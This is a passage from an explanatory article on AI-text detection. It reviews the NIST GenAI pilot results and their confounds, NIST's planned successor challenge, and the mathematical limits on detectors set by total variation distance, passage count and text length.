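Submission 12 did well on every measure. Submission 10 ranked the summaries almost as well, but its calibration score on human-written summaries was close to the 0.25 limit for acceptable calibration, so a threshold of 0.5 could flag many human writers. Submission 25 had the opposite weakness. It gave human-written summaries low scores, but its scores for GPT-4's summaries were not clearly high.

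Some submissions failed completely. Submission 15 scored every summary at or near 0, including all of GPT-3.5's. Its AUROC was 0.48, and its Brier score on the machine-written summaries was 1, the worst possible.

### Rounds two and three

Lee and Iyer (2025), in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, count a detector submission as beating a generator if its AUROC is above 0.5 and the machine part of its Brier score is below 0.25. By this rule, detectors won 52% of the contests in round one, 56% in round two and 76% in round three. In round two, some generator submissions left most detectors with a low AUROC, but only a few led most detectors to score their summaries as human.

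The rule is easy to meet. It ignores the human part of the Brier score, and an AUROC just above 0.5 is enough for a win if the machine scores are high.

The strongest result in round three came from a company that made only one submission per round, so it had little opportunity to tune its detector to the results. Its AUROC on GPT-4's summaries rose from 0.938 in round one to 0.997 in round three, when it also did about as well against 25 of the teams' generator submissions. The human part of its Brier score was 0.0062, about what it would be if the detector scored one human summary near 1 and the other 179 near 0.

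Submission 397, from the company that entered 92 times, had very uneven results, which an average over all the generators would hide. Against seven generator submissions, its AUROC was 0.9972 and its Brier score on machine-written summaries was 0. Against four others, they were 0.4972 and 1. These numbers match a detector that scores every summary 0 or 1 and wrongly flags one human summary in 180. Such a detector would have caught all 315 summaries from the first seven submissions and none of the 40 from the other four.

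Other detectors had similar blind spots. Iyer and colleagues list 27 pairings in round three where the AUROC was 0.5 or lower and the machine part of the Brier score was at least 0.99. Four submissions from the team behind submission 12, the best in round one, gave every summary from two generator submissions a score close to 0.

### Did the detectors improve?

Iyer and colleagues found a larger share of AUROCs close to 1 in each successive round and take this as a sign that detectors generally improved. The evidence is suggestive, but several other things changed at the same time:

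- Eleven detector teams entered round one, and only six returned for round three. If the weaker teams dropped out, the average would rise without any detector getting better.
- Only three generator teams submitted new summaries for round three. One company made 17 of their 21 new submissions, which supplied about half of all the machine summaries in that round.
- The averages count submissions, so a team that entered many versions of one detector had more influence than a team that entered once.
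- Each test set contained the previous one. Teams didn't receive the labels, but they could see how their submissions scored and adjust the next one.

Lee and Iyer add that some detector submissions were not "real", such as one that gave every summary a score of 1. They say such submissions must be removed before anyone draws conclusions from the results, and they describe their own figures as descriptive statistics only.

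The number of human summaries is a more basic limit. Even if a detector flagged none of the 180, its true FPR could be as high as about 1.7%, so the pilot could not have established an FPR of 1%. Submission 397 seems to have wrongly flagged one summary, which is compatible with a true FPR from about 0.01% to 3%. The evidence is weaker still because the 180 summaries cover only 45 topics. NIST measured TPR at a fixed FPR of 10%, which allows 18 wrong flags in round three.

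Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot covered only summaries and that its results may not apply to other data. The pilot also treated every text as wholly human or wholly machine-generated, which left out summaries that a person drafted and a model edited. Lee and Iyer would have liked more developers of the most advanced models to take part. The pilot's two named baseline generators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

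### Why HC3 Plus and the pilot give different pictures

Source-bound text looks almost undetectable in Stowe and Patil's results, but the best submissions to NIST told machine and human text apart nearly perfectly. Much of the difference probably comes from preparation. Stowe and Patil used public detectors as their developers had released or specified them. NIST's teams entered systems for a known task, and most teams in the later rounds had already seen results on similar summaries. Preparation can make a large difference, as on the harder part of HC3 Plus, where ready-made detectors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.59 and an encoder trained on the collection had 0.957.

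A NIST summary could run to 250 words, long enough to show a writer's habits of vocabulary and structure, while many HC3 Plus texts are single sentences. Someone summarizing 25 articles also has many choices about what to include and in what order, whereas someone translating a sentence has almost none.

The generators are a less likely explanation. HC3 Plus used one ordinary version of GPT-3.5, while NIST's teams tried to produce summaries that detectors would mistake for human-written ones. This should have made NIST's pilot harder, and it did for some detectors.

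Part of the contrast comes from which results the studies highlight. NIST's high AUROCs come from the best of many submissions against particular generators, whereas Stowe and Patil report each detector's worst result. None of these studies ran the same detectors on both collections, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. The safest conclusion for anyone checking summaries is that a detector needs to be trained, and its threshold set, on summaries of the same kind, including many written by people.

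### NIST's later text challenge

NIST (2026) set out a plan for a stricter successor to the pilot, in which generators write short narratives on given topics instead of summaries. A new group of participants, called prompters, writes instructions that make the generators produce either accurate accounts or misleading ones that readers are likely to believe. Detectors must estimate whether a model wrote each narrative and what share of the public would believe its main message.

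Teams will submit their detectors as software instead of running them and sending in the scores, as they did before. NIST will run the software on a hidden test set and limit the number of submissions, which should make it much harder to tune a detector to the test. Generator teams may build on approved commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which could bring in the newer models that the pilot lacked.

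The first scored phase was originally scheduled to start in July 2026. By June, NIST's *GenAI* page listed a trial run for September and October but gave no dates for the scored phases and reported no results. The eventual results will cover narratives, so the pilot's 180 human summaries will remain NIST's main evidence on how often detectors wrongly flag human-written summaries.

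## Whether any detector faces a mathematical limit

More training might help a detector that fails on paraphrases or on a new kind of writing, but two papers consider what even the best possible detector could do. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on AUROC and argues that this limit will fall as language models improve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replies that a detector can overcome the limit if it has enough text from the same source. The dispute is mainly about how much human and machine text differ and how much text a detector gets to read.

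### Total variation distance

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. The theory treats each source as a distribution that gives every possible passage a probability. TV is half the sum, over all passages, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if both sources produce the same passages equally often, and 1 if no passage could come from both.

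Suppose only two passages were possible, one plain and one ornate:

| | Plain | Ornate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 80% | 20% |
| People | 30% | 70% |
| Difference | 50 points | 50 points |

TV = (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5

TV is also the largest gap between TPR and FPR that any detector can achieve. Flagging the plain passage gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, and no other rule has a wider gap. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, which is 25% here. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that error-free detection requires a TV of 1, which means that no person could write any passage a model might write.

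### A ceiling on AUROC

The bound follows in four steps:

1. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of passages. The TPR is the probability that a machine passage falls in that set, and the FPR is the same probability for a human passage.
2. These two probabilities differ by at most TV, so TPR ≤ FPR + TV.
3. The TPR can't exceed 1. The ROC curve therefore stays on or below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and levels off once the FPR reaches 1 − TV.
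4. The area above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting it from 1 gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.99 | 0.99995 | 100% |

A teacher who wants to catch 90% of machine essays at an FPR of 1% therefore needs a TV of at least 0.89.

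The best detector may fall well short of these ceilings. In the two-passage example, its AUROC is 0.75, below the ceiling of 0.875. To keep the FPR at 1%, it could flag only one plain passage in 30, chosen at random, and would catch less than 3% of machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues show that the AUROC ceiling is reachable for a machine distribution they construct for the purpose. Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as reachable for every pair of distributions, but only the ceiling on the gap between TPR and FPR at one well-chosen threshold is always reachable.

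Another objection is that the bound is useless because computers don't pick tokens truly at random. They use a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so a model with a limited set of seeds can produce only a limited set of texts. A person would almost never write one of those texts word for word, so the true TV is nearly 1. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that no practical detector could work out which texts are in the set without knowing the seed, so the bound still holds, with a negligible correction, for detectors that run in a reasonable time.

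### Does TV shrink as models improve?

The bound is a theorem, but it doesn't establish how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models imitate people more closely and so reduce TV. They tested this in two small experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned three-token sequences from an artificial language, and the larger networks had a smaller TV. The second compared four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, a collection of web pages. Possible passages are too numerous to estimate a probability for each, so the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The TV between these sequences also fell as the models grew. But grouping tokens hides most of the differences between texts, so the full TV could be much larger and need not follow the same trend.

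The models in both experiments also learned only to imitate text. Companies train chatbots further, for example to follow instructions, and this seems to make their writing less like people's. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave models the same human-written openings before and after such training, and detectors flagged the continuations more often after the training. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) also found higher detection accuracy after further training in a small test, with 97.3% on a model without it and 100% on some versions with it.

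It is less clear whether newer models are harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) found that they were not, but its detectors had been trained on less text from the older models. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, the newest models' text was somewhat harder to classify, though the age of the detector mattered more. People can also train a model specifically to sound human, and *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that models trained further on real social media posts were much harder to detect.

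None of these studies measures TV directly, but a detector's results set a lower bound on it, because TV must be at least TPR − FPR. A detector's failure doesn't show that TV is small, because a better detector might succeed. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors and tested each on scientific abstracts rewritten by the model it was trained to detect. The median TPR was 99.9% at an FPR of 1%, so TV was typically at least about 0.99 for this kind of text. The models include releases from as late as August 2026, so this is strong evidence that recent models have not already made detection impossible, at least for abstracts rewritten with the study's prompts.

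In the same experiment, some detectors did badly even though TV was large, because of outdated training data rather than a mathematical limit. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, a newer Meta model, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught nearly all of them. A detector trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites.

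Paraphrasing results need the same care. Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased machine text repeatedly and saw large drops in detection, but OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector still caught 60% of paraphrased text at a 1% FPR, so TV was at least 0.59. Paraphrasing only the machine text can even raise TV, if the paraphraser leaves traces of its own. Running the same paraphraser over both human and machine text can't raise TV, because a detector could have paraphrased the originals itself. This fits Shill and Nandi's finding that no detector improved significantly when they altered both human and machine text.

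Someone who knew the human distribution exactly could reduce TV to zero. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) calculates how much editing this takes. Suppose that at every position a model picks one of two words 80% of the time, while a particular human source picks each half the time. An editor who replaces 37.5% of the tokens at random, always with the less common word, makes the choices match:

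0.625 × 80% = 50%

No detector could then tell the edited text apart from that source. Real editors don't know these probabilities, so the result shows what is possible in principle rather than what a paraphraser achieves.

TV distance is still hard to estimate. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies how to estimate it between two language models by querying both, but nobody can query human writing that way.

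### Which human writers?

TV also depends on whose writing stands for "human". Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that each student has a separate distribution, which a teacher doesn't know. The bound then applies to every student or group:

group's FPR ≥ TPR − TV between the group's writing and machine text

If the TV between one student's writing and machine text is 0.05, and a university wants an FPR of at most 1% for every student, no detector that meets this limit can catch more than 6% of machine essays. If 10% of students write that close to machine text and a detector catches 80% of machine essays, its average FPR across all students must be at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%.

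Garland chose these figures as illustrations. Nobody has measured how many students write that much like a model, but the same formula gives an upper limit. If a detector catches 90% of machine text with an average FPR of 0.1%, at most 0.12% of writers can be within 0.05 of that text. Pangram's near-zero error rates on unedited machine text therefore imply that very few of the people who wrote those test passages are that close. The share could be higher in a class of language learners, or when the machine text is a rewritten student draft.

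Garland also expects more overlap on constrained tasks, such as summarizing an article in 500 words. This is plausible, but the best round-three submission in NIST's pilot had an AUROC of 0.997 on GPT-4's summaries. By the bound, TV for those summaries must have been at least about 0.92, allowing for sampling error. Single-sentence translations are a better candidate for high overlap, since even detectors trained on them did poorly.

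### Adding up evidence from several passages

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the bound for a single passage but reply that a detector often has more than one, such as all the posts from a social media account. If the passages are independent and all come from the same source, combining them makes detection more reliable, even when the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is small for each passage.

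In the two-passage example, a detector can count the plain passages and flag the whole collection if their share is above 55%, halfway between the human and machine rates.

| Passages | Plain passages needed for a flag | TPR | FPR | TV for the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 22% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 6 | 97% | 5% | 0.92 |
| 20 | 12 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.98 |

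The proof uses the same counting rule. For n independent passages, it guarantees:

TV for the collection ≥ 1 − 2 × exp(−n × TV²/2)

With a TV of 0.5 per passage, 40 passages guarantee a combined TV of at least 0.987. With a TV of 0.1, the same guarantee takes 1,000 passages, because the number needed grows with 1/TV² and a TV one-fifth as large therefore needs 25 times as many. The formula is conservative, and the table shows that 20 passages can be enough where it gives 40. Still, a TV of 0.1 would be too low to classify a single essay reliably, and would be workable only for a source with many passages, such as a very active account.

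The paper's experiments are weaker support for the theory than its proof. On 500 news articles and 500 GPT-2 continuations, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else probably contributed, perhaps passages that appeared in both training and test pairs. In another experiment, the estimated AUROC of the best detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample that small, so two sets of human-written articles would also look very different by this measure.

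### Where independence fails

Sadasivan and colleagues answer that sentences in one document depend on each other, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues do cover dependent sentences, for which their formula requires more text.

One person's essays are not independent samples of human writing either. Suppose 30% of people always write plainly and 70% always write ornately. A single passage has a 30% chance of being plain, as before. With 20 essays from each person, the counting rule flags the same 30% of people, but the evidence against them now looks overwhelming. Collecting more work from a student can therefore reinforce a mistake unless the detector accounts for how individual writers vary.

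The source may also change from passage to passage. If a person writes half of an account's posts, the average difference from human writing is half as large, and a detector needs about four times as many posts. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) includes this effect in its bounds, and *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) extends the analysis to dependent sentences.

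More text can never make the best detector worse, as Schnell notes, but it may not reduce the error to zero. If a model reproduces a human text from memory one time in ten, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text can't exceed 0.9, however long the texts are.

### How much text one passage needs

The same reasoning applies to the tokens in a single passage. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that when the suspected model is known, the error rates of its tests fall exponentially with text length. *How Short Is Too Short?* gives a formula for detectors that average one number per token:

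tokens needed = (1/ρ) × ((a × σ₀ + b × σ₁) / gap)²

The gap is the difference between the machine and human averages per token, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations for human and machine tokens. Theterms a and b depend on the target rates, with a equal to 2.33 for an FPR of 1% and b equal to 0.84 for a TPR of 80%. The factor ρ corrects for dependence between tokens. With a gap of 0.25, standard deviations of 1 and no dependence, a detector needs about 160 tokens. If ρ is 0.54, meaning that 100 tokens carry as much evidence as 54 independent ones, it needs about 300. Halving the gap would quadruple both numbers.

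The paper also tested real detectors on text from two small open models. It set a separate threshold for each length, aiming for an FPR of 5%.

| Tokens | TPR, mean log-probability | TPR, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 11% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% |
| 100 | 21% | 29% |
| 200 | 36% | 59% |

Mean log-probability did no better than guessing at ten tokens and, by extrapolation, would need about 1,100 tokens to reach a TPR of 80%. These limits are specific to the two scores, and a detector that uses more of the information in the text could need fewer tokens.

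Length can also change the FPR. A score averaged over fewer tokens varies more, so more short human passages cross a threshold set on long ones. In theory, a threshold with an FPR of 1% at 200 tokens has an FPR of 12% at 50 tokens, if the average score of human passages stays the same. With a threshold set for an FPR of 5% at 200 tokens, Binoculars flagged 17% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29% at ten. Shill and Nandi found Binoculars stable down to 50 words, so the effect may depend on the texts. For mean log-probability, the FPR fell to 1% at ten tokens, because the scoring model predicts short human passages less well.
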